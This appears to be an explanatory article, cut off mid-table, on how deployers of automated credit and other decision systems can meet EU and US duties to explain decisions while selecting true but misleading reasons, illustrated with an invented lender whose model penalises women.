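# Adversarial compliance with legal rights to explanation of automated decisions

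## What adversarial compliance means, and how automated decisions are explained

Adversarial compliance with a right to explanation means meeting the wording of a duty to explain while choosing explanations that serve the organisation giving them against the person receiving them. The duty falls on organisations that let software make decisions about people or prepare those decisions for a human to approve. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* (Douglas, 2025) describes the use of such automated decisions in hiring, healthcare triage, policing and credit. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer, whether it built the software or bought it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act require some deployers to explain their decisions to the people affected, and United States law requires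 the same of lenders. None of these laws requires a deployer to hand over its software, so someone has to choose what goes into the explanation, usually the deployer.

### One refused loan

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the problem with an invented case. Bob lends money with the help of a model that uses each applicant's income, gender and years worked. Alice applies, Bob refuses her, and she asks why.

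Suppose the model gives one point for every €1,000 of yearly income, up to 40 points; five points for every year in the current job, up to 25; and 20 points for being a man. Bob lends to anyone with 65 points or more. Alice earns €30,000 a year and has held her job for three years, so she gets 30 + 15 + 0 = 45 points, and Bob turns her down.

The model first turned Alice's data into a number, the score. A cut-off that Bob had set, the threshold, then turned the score into a refusal. Most credit models work this way, though in many of them the score is the estimated probability that the applicant will default, so the lender refuses when it is above the threshold.

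Anyone can read the reasons for Alice's refusal off Bob's list of points. Douglas makes the same observation about a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a loan officer can follow by hand. Real lenders often use much larger models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose model adds up the outputs of several hundred trees. The bank must still give a rejected applicant its main reasons in writing, but it has no list of points to copy them from. It has to run a separate method on the model after the fact and report the result, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Three kinds matter here, and Alice's loan is simple enough to illustrate each.

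### Three ways to explain a score

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. A typical explanation is "your low income counted against you", and the best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. To explain why Alice scored only 45 points, feature attribution has to compare her with a baseline, which can be another person or an average of many people.

Two baselines for Alice are a man who earns €35,000 and has been in his job for two years, and a woman who earns €40,000 and has been in hers for five. Bob would lend to both, and each has exactly 65 points.

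| | Alice's points | Approved man | Alice's shortfall against him | Approved woman | Alice's shortfall against her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Years in job | 15 | 10 | −5 | 25 | 10 |
| Gender | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |

Gender accounts for all of Alice's shortfall if the baseline is the man, and none of it if the baseline is the woman, in which case Alice learns that she should earn more and stay put. Both calculations are correct. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, so the baseline should be a profile close to the line for approval. This sensible restriction rules out comparing Alice with a millionaire, but it doesn't determine which of these two people to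 use, since both are on the line.

Bob's points add up, so the shares are easy to compute. When inputs interact, even an honest lender has to choose how to measure each one's effect. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency adds 3 and a run of credit inquiries adds 2.5. SHAP-type methods average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the baseline's values to the applicant's, so they split the joint 4 into 2 and 2. A notice with room for two reasons would then name the delinquency and the inquiries, even though correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the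 notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score fails in other cases. If a single penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking counts neither factor as a cause.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to a person's data would have changed the decision, instead of giving shares. In Hinns and colleagues' example, Bob tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This holds exactly with the numbers above, since 40 + 25 = 65. But another true counterfactual is that Alice would have had 65 points and got the loan if she had been a man, with everything else unchanged.

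Which of these counts as the explanation depends on how the size of a change is measured. If the smallest change is the one that alters the fewest facts, the explanation is gender, because income and job tenure are both capped and neither can raise Alice's score to the threshold on its own. A lender that instead measures how far each fact must change has to put euros and years on one scale. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. They also warn that changes to recorded facts do not correspond neatly to actions people can take. For example, Alice might follow the advice about income and move to a job that pays €40,000, but her years in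 the job would drop to zero and her score would fall from 45 to 40.

The third method is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the original, and to show people the surrogate instead. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original. Suppose Bob's surrogate is the rule "we lend to people who earn at least €35,000", and he tests it on ten past applicants, six men and four women. The rule matches the model on all six men and on two women with low incomes, whom both the rule and the model refuse. The other two women earn €38,000 and €45,000 and have been in their jobs for four and three years. The rule would approve them, but the model gives them 58 and 55 points and refuses them. The rule therefore matches the model on eight of the ten applicants, a fidelity of 80%.

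The rule and the model both refuse Alice, but the rule is wrong about why. If she believes it and raises her income to €35,000, the model gives her 50 points and Bob refuses her again. Fidelity measures how often a surrogate's outputs match the model's, and a surrogate can match an output for a reason that does not play the same part in the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard such simplified models as useful for teaching trained professionals who need to predict what a system will do and where it might fail. They are more doubtful about giving these models to people as explanations.

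### Four answers to Alice

Bob now has to write to Alice, and he could send any of four letters.

He could write that Alice did not meet his lending criteria, which is true of everyone he has refused. He could blame a missed payment on an earlier loan, which would be false because the model has no such input. He could send the counterfactual about €10,000 and two more years, which is true, but which he selected because it leaves out gender. Or he could write: "Our model scores women lower than men with the same record. A man with your income and job tenure would have got this loan. As a woman you need an income of €40,000 and five years in your job." That is also a simplification, because it leaves out the points and the caps, and she could not rebuild the model from it.

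| Answer | True of the model? | Gives a reason specific to Alice? | Selected to serve Bob against her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Yes | No | Often |
| False | No | Only in appearance | Yes |
| True but selected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest simplification | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the selected answer is both technically valid and strategic. It is technically valid because someone with access to the model could change Alice's income and tenure as the letter describes, rerun the model and get an approval instead of a refusal. The false answer fails this check. The generic answer may be just as self-serving, but it contains nothing to check, as a reader can see from the letter alone. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) make the same distinction in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. They treat technically correct explanations that the provider knowingly picks for its own benefit as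 a separate problem from fabricated explanations and from "spam" explanations padded with superfluous features.

Psychologists call the human version paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements. In the paper's example, a recruiter who has found exactly one suitable candidate truthfully tells her that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Bob's letter works the same way. It gives a true reply to Alice's direct question, from which she will conclude that her income and tenure decided the matter.

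Adversarial compliance has a legal precursor in creative compliance, which McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes as keeping to the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. British employers avoided national insurance contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When the law came to cover payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, they switched to fine wine, which the legal definition left out. A deployer with a duty to explain automated decisions may find similar gaps in the law, but it also has leeway in the explanation methods themselves, because several correct explanations exist before any question of legal interpretation arises.

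It is hard to say what separates the selected answer from the honest simplification. Omission can't be the test, because both letters omit things and some simplification is necessary. Barocas and colleagues stress that every usable explanation of this type withholds most of the model by design, since a model may use a very large number of inputs and a letter covering all of them would overwhelm its reader. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), also discussing credit scoring, adds that the raw output of explanation methods is alien to people without machine-learning experience.

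Whether an omission is adversarial depends mostly on two questions: would the omitted matter change what the recipient concludes or does next, and did the deployer leave it out for that reason? The omitted fact would give Alice grounds to contest the refusal, whereas without it she has only a savings plan. Knowing the point values would not give her such grounds. The first question has a formal counterpart in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which observes that people who act on partial information may end up worse off and derives a condition that explanations must meet to avoid misleading people into harming themselves.

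Simplifying honestly also means telling people how far the simplification holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample card, built on a German credit dataset, that advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card also states that the advice holds only as long as she does not open a checking account, that her housing does not matter, and that changing jobs might alter the result. A similar card would at least have warned Alice against taking the better-paid job.

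The second question, about the deployer's reason, is harder to answer. Another lender's model might have no gender term and the same 65-point threshold for everyone. That lender could send Alice the same sentence about €10,000 and two more years, and it would be a fair and nearly complete account. So classifying the sentence requires knowing what else was true of the model and why the lender chose these words. Goethals and colleagues accordingly exclude cases where a provider gives a poor explanation because it doesn't know what the recipient needs. A lender whose software happens to list income first may mislead Alice just as badly, and may well fall short of its legal duty, but this is not adversarial compliance.

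### Why a deployer would choose its words

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds diagnostic software with doctors wants the most helpful explanation it can find. A bank that refuses a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has reason to make that difficult.

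The most obvious motive is to hide discrimination. Using explanations to make a model look fairer than it is, known as fairwashing, harms people like Alice, who lose the chance to contest a decision because they never learn the grounds for doing so. A broader motive is to limit liability, for errors as well as bias. Goethals and colleagues imagine a maker of self-driving cars that attributes an accident to outside factors, which draws attention away from a design flaw. A third motive is profit. Barocas and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation for a loan always assumes some interest rate, and a lender could base its advice on whichever rate earns it the most. None of these motives is a legitimate reason to choose one true explanation over another, because each depends on keeping the recipient from learning something that the duty to explain exists to tell her.

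Lenders can have fair reasons to limit what they explain, including protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming. A lender that has paid for a good model may reasonably decline to publish it, and Barocas and colleagues accept that offering applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, could eventually let outsiders reconstruct the model. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, lists both the bank's intellectual property and the applicant's ability to contest the decision among the criteria for judging an explanation. Gaming means changing an input without changing what it is supposed to indicate, as when an applicant gets her employer to bring forward a bonus so that one year's income looks better. Lenders, and arguably other borrowers, have a fair interest in preventing this.

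These two interests can justify giving less detail, such as leaving out the points, the caps and the exact threshold, but it is much harder to see how they could justify not mentioning gender. Alice cannot game her gender, and a competitor who learns that Bob's model penalises women has learned very little about how to build a credit model. A rough test of whether a motive is legitimate or a pretext is whether the deployer could openly state it in the letter. A deployer could write "We do not publish our point values", but not "We picked the reasons that do not mention your gender".

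Goethals and colleagues describe one case that fits neither group, in which a provider avoids certain true explanations because they would reinforce a stereotype. The intention may be good, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision. Alice would have reason to doubt it too, since she would receive the same letter whether the omission was well-meant or self-serving.

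## The duty to explain in European law

Bob's letter about €10,000 more income and two more years in the job is true, so a ban on false statements would not prohibit it. The letter breaks European law only if a duty to explain requires more than one true reason. Three EU laws are relevant to a refused consumer loan, and they differ in when they apply and what they entitle the applicant to.

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets |
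|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic |
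| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

### The GDPR and the missing right

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It defines the controller as the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in Alice's case is Bob. Article 13 requires him to give people certain information when he collects data from them, and Article 14 requires the same when he gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people ask for the information later, together with a copy of their data. For the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the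 processing. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Controllers may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where controllers rely on contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) adds restrictions for sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, so Bob's model does not breach Article 22(4), regardless of whether it breaches equality law.

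None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. That right appears only in Recital 71, which repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves.

As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* recounts, scholars disagreed for years over whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Supporters of the narrow reading argued that the legislature must have deliberately left a right to explanation out of the binding text. They added that Articles 13 and 14 require information about automated decision-making when the data is obtained, before there is any decision to explain, so the same words in Article 15 might require only a general description of the system. Their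 opponents argued that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

Courts also disagreed. An Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar line. But in *SCHUFA*, a German credit-scoring case, the Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court before it rules, wanted both the aggregate weights and the reasons for the individual result.

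A general description of Bob's model would have been more useful to Alice than his letter. An honest account of the aggregate weights would have to include the 20 of the 85 available points that go only to men. Bob can leave this out of the letter because it addresses only her case. He therefore has more room to avoid disclosing it under a rule that requires only an individual reason than under one that also requires the weights.

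### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ended the dispute in February 2025 with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the information did not enable her to understand how the bureau had arrived at its forecast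 of her behaviour. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna rejected her application, saying that the bureau had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which referred the matter to the CJEU in 2022. The information that the bureau had sent CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the profile that led to the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

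The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The Court based this partly on a comparison of the word "meaningful" across language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance, while the German and English words can also mean intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful, relevant, important and intelligible.

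For automated decisions, the Court reasoned, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also cited earlier cases holding that the right of access must let people check that a controller is processing their data lawfully.

The Court held that a controller cannot meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a model's complexity does not excuse the controller, which must describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court added that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the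 result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

### Bob's letter under the judgment

Bob would rely on that last sentence. His letter is short, Alice can understand it, and it describes how a variation in her data would have changed the result. The Court cannot have meant that he must list every variation, since there are far too many, and it expressly did not require him to disclose the full algorithm.

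Most of the judgment is against Bob, though. His model used Alice's gender, and she can't tell that from the letter. The twenty points for men are among the "principles actually applied". The Court read Article 15(1)(h) as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and gender is hard to call irrelevant when changing it alone would have reversed the refusal. Alice also can't check whether Bob processes her data lawfully, or contest the decision on its weakest point, if she doesn't know that gender was used. The sentence on variations helps Bob less than it seems to, because it concerns whether an explanation is transparent and intelligible, and the Court also required relevant information. The better reading is that the letter fails, but the Court left the assessment to national judges, and one of them could read the sentence on variations literally and accept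 the letter.

Bob could improve his chances by adding, "We used your income, your gender and your years in your current job." Alice would then know which data he used, as the judgment requires, but not that she lost 20 points for being a woman. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the requirement more fully, saying that people must be able to understand which data the controller used "and how they have been used". Bob's extra line would not meet that requirement, but the press release is not binding, and the corresponding paragraph of the judgment lacks those words. Alice would have to argue from the phrase "principles actually applied" and from the purpose of the right.

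The extra line at least gives her a hint. With sixty inputs instead of three, the hint would be faint, and with some models there would be no hint. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* warns that seemingly neutral data can bring gender or race into a credit score by proxy. A lender using such a model could truthfully list every input without mentioning gender.

These readings all assume that it is possible to give people an explanation they can use to contest a decision. Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc methods can produce one.

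### Checking whether the explanation is true

The Vienna court suspected that the bureau's account was simply wrong. It therefore asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that it is accurate. Without that, it reasoned, any controller could give out incorrect information and the right would be worthless. An expert whom the court had appointed had drawn up a minimum list for CK:

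- the personal data that the bureau had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the bureau had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her verify all this, the expert wanted the bureau to add a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

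The CJEU did not adopt the list. Its answer entitles CK to a true explanation but gives her no right to verify it herself. She may check that her personal data are correct, but that follows from the general right of access, not from the right to meaningful information about the logic. If the bureau withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, she can demand it. If that profile differs from the score she received, the bureau must explain the difference, and so must describe how it arrived at the real result.

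A right to verify accuracy would not have helped Alice much, because Bob's letter is accurate. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her more if it had also included their data. She could have looked for a man with her income and three years in the job and found that he had 65 points. The expert meant the list to expose false explanations, but it would have exposed this selective one too.

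Such a list contains other people's data, and a bureau will usually regard its formula as a trade secret. The Court ruled that a controller that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The interests must be weighed case by case, so a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The Court therefore held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian statute that generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

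After this judgment, a deployer can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrets. But Bob has answered the question without claiming a secret, so the procedure does not require him to send anything to the authority. The authority could still demand his model under its general investigative powers, and German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals. However, somebody has to give the authority a reason to investigate, and Bob worded his answer so that Alice would not have one.

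### When a score is itself a decision

If a bureau calculates a score and a lender refuses the loan, the bureau can tell an applicant who asks why that it decided nothing, and the lender can reply that it did not calculate the score. The CJEU addressed this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), named after the German credit bureau. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The bureau then owes the explanation, even though the refusal comes from someone else. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* involved the same arrangement, with the phone operator in the lender's place, and the CJEU suspended that case until it had decided *SCHUFA*.

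Suppose Bob had bought Alice's score from a bureau and refused everyone below 65. He could truthfully write that her score was too low, and he might not know that the score depends on gender. The bureau does know, and after *SCHUFA* Alice can put her question to it.

The duty may not apply when a lender does not "draw strongly" on the score. If Bob employs a loan officer who reads the score alongside the applicant's other papers and sometimes overrides it, the decision is arguably not based solely on automated processing. Bob could then argue that he owes Alice no information about the logic, even if she was refused because of the 20 missing points. She could reply that controllers must provide this information "at least in those cases", which does not limit the duty to solely automated decisions. Employing an officer who always follows the score would not help Bob, because he would still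 be drawing strongly on it. A lender that wants to avoid explaining its decisions therefore has some reason to involve a human who occasionally overrides the score, and to record those overrides.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 largely stops consumer lenders from avoiding the duty to explain by involving a human in the decision. Member states had to write it into national law and apply it from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, however much a human contributes. Consumers may then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They may also give their own view and ask for a review.

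The phrase "effects on the decision" counts against Bob's letter, because the processing of Alice's gender had a decisive effect and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. In his favour, the directive does not define "logic" and has no equivalent of "actually applied". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* argues that the content of the right remains vague and could be anything from a notice that the lender used an AI system, through the factors that mattered in the individual case, to a full set of formulas. The paper proposes reading the directive in light of the GDPR because the wording is so similar. If courts do that, the "actually applied" requirement from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would cover the directive too, and Bob would be in the same position as under the GDPR.

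Article 18(3) of the directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Gender is none of these, so Bob's model very likely breaches the directive however he explains its decisions. His letter mentions only income and job tenure, which a lawful model would consider, so it conceals the breach from the person best placed to complain about it.

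The paper proposes replacing technical explanation with justification. A lender would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal, much as we expect judges to give reasons based on law and not a report of their thoughts. This would probably produce letters that people can understand. Bob could not honestly justify taking off 20 points for being a woman, but he could leave that out, write that an income of €30,000 and three years in the job did not show sufficient ability to repay, and cite the directive. A judge's published reasons may also differ from what moved the judge, but a system of appeals exists to test whether they hold up, and Alice has no such system for her letter. In her case, a standard that deliberately separates the stated reasons from how the decision was made would make it easier to hide the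 gender term.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains an express right to explanation. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in hiring, education and creditworthiness assessment. Critical infrastructure systems, listed in point 2, are excluded. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that she herself considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision.

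The duty falls on the deployer even if another company, which the Act calls the provider, built the system. Article 13 requires the provider to supply information that lets deployers interpret the output. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could include explanation cards in this information, and that deployers could use the cards to write the explanation for the affected person. If the provider never told the deployer that gender affects the output, the deployer could hardly tell the affected person.

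Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive contains such a right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) likewise concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to explanation does. BEUC is the umbrella group of European consumer organisations and had campaigned for the article. Before the Act's adoption, an opinion piece on the site of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked what Article 86 adds if the GDPR contains a right to explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since confirmed that the GDPR contains one.

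That leaves Article 86 of the AI Act with mostly decisions in which a human really takes part. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a recruiter who uses a ranking but interviews candidates and makes up her own mind, or a loan officer who exercises real judgement. If Alice wanted the money for her own small business, she would not be a consumer under the credit directive, and Article 86 would be her best route to an explanation.

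Article 86 would impose a weaker duty than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Bob could describe the role of the system by writing that the model calculates a score and his officer takes it into account, which is true and does not mention gender. Article 86 requires him to explain only the "main" elements of the decision. Of Alice's 45 points, income supplied 30, job tenure 15 and gender none, so he could present income and tenure as the main elements. But gender is the only single fact that, if different, would have raised her score to 65, so a court that asked what determined the decision would find it hard to leave gender out. Article 86 does not specify how to rank the elements, however, and where an officer has decided, Bob can give the officer's reasons and say little about how the model reached its score.

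BEUC would close this gap by interpretation. It argues that the purposive reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86, because that article uses the word "meaningful" and concerns a right to explanation. An explanation would then have to enable people to recognise an infringement of the AI Act or another law, for example discrimination by gender or age. Bob's letter clearly fails on that reading. But BEUC is an interest group, and it asks for official guidelines because it fears that the right could otherwise become purely formal. It also wants deployers to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline when they think they owe no explanation.

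### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. On paper, the right to explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

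However, the right concerns the output of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies the systems in that annex as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. One can argue that no system is high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The opposing argument is that Annex III already exists and Article 86 refers to it directly. The legislature also justified the delay mainly by missing technical standards and authorities that member states had not yet set up, and a lender can tell an applicant why it refused her without a technical standard.

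On the text of the Act, nobody can rely on Article 86 against the deployer of an ordinary Annex III system before 2 December 2027, whether or not the system is already high-risk in law. Article 86 does not cover the system if it is not yet high-risk, and if it is, the transitional rule in Article 111(2) takes its deployer out of the Act for now. Under that rule, as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules take effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers, and any system that decides about somebody today is in service before 2 December 2027.

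A court might still hesitate, because the recital on this transitional period mentions giving providers enough time and their duty to comply after a redesign, but not affected people losing a right against deployers. However, the article itself refers to operators and to the whole regulation, and a recital is a weak basis for reading it otherwise.

The exemption also continues after 2 December 2027, because under the same recital it depends on when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market. A bank could install a scoring system in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86, provided the vendor first sold that model in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders and employers have no such deadline. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so how long they stay exempt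 will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

For now, Alice's case depends on the GDPR and, if her loan is recent enough, on the national rules under the credit directive. The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus on AI was one part of a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, and another part would amend the data protection rules. Only the AI part became law in July 2026. It amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

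In the Commission's draft, Article 22 would let a controller rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. Lenders would be freer to automate, but this would not in itself change what they must explain. People in Alice's position are more worried by another proposed change, which would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The CJEU held in 2023, in a case about a patient's medical records, that people need not give reasons for an access request. Under the draft, Bob could object that Alice only wants evidence for a discrimination claim.

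## Principal reasons for credit denials in United States law

In the United States, Bob's model would be illegal whatever he wrote to Alice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to explain adverse actions, which include refusing credit, closing an account and worsening its terms. The lender must either give the affected person a written statement of specific reasons or tell them how to get one.

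Unlike the GDPR's right, the duty applies whether software or a loan officer refused the application. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, even if she never asks why. Business borrowers also get notices, though the rules on form and timing differ somewhat.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, summarised the purposes of the duty to explain credit denials in a circular published in the Federal Register in 2022. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal have less reason to discriminate. Applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit record or point out that the lender relied on wrong information.

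### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the statement to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the adverse action. Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official interpretation of section 1002.9, *Comment for 1002.9*.

Bob could not write only that Alice did not meet his lending criteria, because Regulation B treats a reference to internal standards or a failed score as insufficient. He also could not falsely cite a missed payment, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The CFPB penalised Citi in 2023 partly for giving applicants false reasons. His remaining option is the letter about income and job tenure, which is true but omits gender. But for credit scoring systems, the regulation's official interpretation forbids lenders to leave out any factor that "was a principal reason for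 adverse action".

European law has no sentence as direct as this one. Bob's model has only three inputs, so he could hardly claim that he lacked the space to list them. He would have to list sex as a reason and so admit to breaking ECOA. Congress expected the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination in this way.

An American notice can still tell the applicant less about each factor than a European explanation does. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Alice would learn that her income, job tenure and sex counted against her, but not by how much or what would have been enough. Under EU law, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to an explanation of the principles that the lender actually applied.

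Lenders also gain less from involving a human than they would under Article 86 of the AI Act. If an applicant's score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses her, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. The lender may give the officer's reasons alone only if the applicant passed the scoring stage, and those reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed.

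### The second list of reasons

Refused applicants often get another list, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires. Its notice duties apply to anyone, including employers, landlords and insurers, who takes adverse action because of something in a credit report. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with its "key factors", which the statute defines as all relevant reasons adversely affecting the person's score, in order of importance (quoted in CFPB, 2024). The list generally has at most four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

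Key factors explain the credit score, which usually comes from a credit bureau, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose a bureau bases its score on card use, credit history and inquiries, and a lender refuses someone mainly because of her income. The key factors could be correct and never mention income. The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B therefore provides that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

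The applicant can't get the missing reasons from the bureau. Under examination procedures published by the Federal Reserve, the notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. After *SCHUFA*, a European bureau must itself give an explanation if its score largely determines the refusal.

FCRA's ranking of factors by their effect on the score again depends on a baseline. The choice of principal reasons under Regulation B also depends on one, and the regulation's official interpretation gives guidance on which baseline to use.

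### One score and two notices

According to the interpretation, "Various methods will meet the requirements of the regulation." It describes two, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The average is taken either over applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or over all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

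Suppose Alice applies to an American lender whose scorecard has six factors, none of them gender. One is the share of her college's former students who defaulted on their student loans, and a high share earns few points. Alice scores 90, below the pass mark of 120.

| Factor | Alice's points | Average, barely approved | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
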